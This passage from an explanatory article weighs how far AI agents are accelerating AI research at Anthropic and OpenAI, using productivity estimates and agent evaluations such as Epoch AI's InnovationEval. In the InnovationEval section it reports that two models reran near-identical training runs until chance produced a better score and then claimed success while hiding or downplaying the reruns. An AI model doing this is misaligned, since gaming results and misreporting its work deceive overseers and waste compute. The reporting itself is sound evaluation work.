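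The estimate depends much more on the quality of the code. In METR's trial, programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI inflated Anthropic's line count to the same degree, the company's real output rose about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, and gets a labour multiplier between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is higher, at about 2.5. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the method.

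That is far below 10 or 12, although it describes an earlier period. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so code per person had probably risen further by October. Anthropic's staff reported a median gain of 4 times in March, a third of the October figure. Still, coding alone is unlikely to account for a tenfold gain, which would take 100 times as much code in Kwa's formula. With 8 times as much code, the other half of a researcher's work would have to be 12.5 times as productive to reach that gain.

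### What agents can do alone

A labour multiplier for people who use AI does not measure how well agents would do without people. OpenAI's second report on research acceleration, published on 18 November 2026, tracks agent use, lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. Its most relevant result for the argument from sleep, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

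This success rate is too low for agents to keep making progress on a project all night. In the earlier model, where an agent is left alone for 16 hours on one long task, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would work for a little under four hours on average before getting stuck. Adding those hours to a normal supervised day gives a labour multiplier of about 1.5 instead of 3. If the agent could recognise each failure and start again, and 46% of its attempts succeeded, the multiplier would be about 1.9.

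These estimates assume that OpenAI's tasks resemble the steps of a longer project, which may not be true. People choose which tasks to delegate, and they may pick the easiest ones or the ones they are stuck on. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

InnovationEval, the test from Epoch AI, gives agents a much harder assignment. According to Owen, they had to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

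On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times Sol achieved only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them at all. If an agent does this overnight, someone has to discover that the experiment failed, and a company that missed the problem might waste large amounts of compute on a useless method.

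Newer models did better, mainly because they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. No model matched the original, even when given the paper's text, so having the right idea was not enough to reproduce it.

A team led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton University found similar weaknesses when it tested a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the team gave the system the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well, but the original authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method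 failed. It also left much of its time and computing unused, so longer hours would not have helped.

None of this contradicts a doubling of progress at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher needs 2 hours to choose an idea and interpret the result, and 12 hours to write the code to test it. If an agent reduces the coding to one hour, the researcher can test an idea in 3 hours of work instead of 14, and so can test 4.7 times as many ideas, even if the agent contributes none of them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found much the same division of work at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

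A tenfold labour multiplier is harder to reconcile with these tests. In the example, even instant coding would make the researcher only 7 times as fast, because the other 2 hours of work remain. A tenfold gain is possible only if the work that AI does not speed up originally took less than a tenth of a researcher's time. Anthropic's AI would therefore have to help a great deal with choosing and interpreting experiments, as well as with coding. It could do so without being able to manage a whole project, for instance by criticising a plan or summarising a hundred earlier results.

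The tests may also understate what agents can do. Anthropic's staff use internal models that are stronger than the public ones Epoch AI tested. InnovationEval so far covers a single discovery, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong training method would also fail, so a fairer comparison would give the same assignment to several people who did not know the answer. Still, a company that replaced its researchers with agents in October 2026 would have lost the people who chose its ideas.

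### A single jump or a faster trend

Anthropic's average pace over the year is not enough to tell whether its progress will stay fast. The table shows three invented histories in which the company makes as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as it used to make in two years. In the first, it gains a year of progress at once in February 2026 and otherwise continues at its old pace. In the second, it moves at double the old pace throughout. In the third, progress starts at 1.2 times the old pace and accelerates steadily to 3.1 times after a year.

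| Years of earlier progress since October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Lasting rise | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Compounding growth | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

In April 2026, the lasting rise and compounding growth differ by less than three months of progress at the earlier pace. Nobody could tell them apart reliably, because the year has only a few models and the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the scale used. The single jump is easier to recognise, because most of the year's gain would come from one model.

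Claude Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's scores, suggests that the improvement might be temporary if Anthropic had used an unusual amount of training compute. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks. METR's finding on training compute and Kaplan's account of the company's 2026 models both make the compute explanation less likely.

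The unreleased models are better evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone were compatible with a jump at Mythos and the same trend before and after it. The later internal models do not fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result surprised some close observers, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

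The effect of a one-time gain in labour would fade gradually, so it would not produce a jump as sharp as the one in the table. In the earlier example with equal weights, if labour had tripled in October 2025 and then grown at its old rate, software progress would have averaged 1.36 times its usual pace over the following year, and overall progress 1.18 times. A one-time ninefold increase would have brought overall progress to 1.39 times its usual pace, and reaching 1.9 times would have required a one-time increase of about a hundredfold.

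If METR's main estimate is right, Anthropic has gained much more than agents could provide just by working around the clock, and the gain has probably grown during the year. The lowest estimates, between 1.1 and 1.2, would still be consistent with a single tripling.

Growing help from AI can speed up research without compounding, because feedback below the threshold for an explosion only raises the pace to a new steady level. Cotra writes that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details of METR's work on bottlenecks are redacted.

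AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than automated research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested how well several curves, including a straight line and one that rises ever more steeply, predicted results they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A new training method like this could speed up progress whether people or agents discovered it.

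More data should soon help show whether the speedup is a single jump, a lasting rise or compounding growth. Between October 2026 and April 2027, Anthropic would make half a year's progress at its earlier pace after a single jump, one year's worth with a lasting rise and two years' worth with compounding growth. Those differences are large enough to show up even in a noisy index. But Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the answers right. Unless the company adds harder tests, the measured pace could level off while the models continue to improve.
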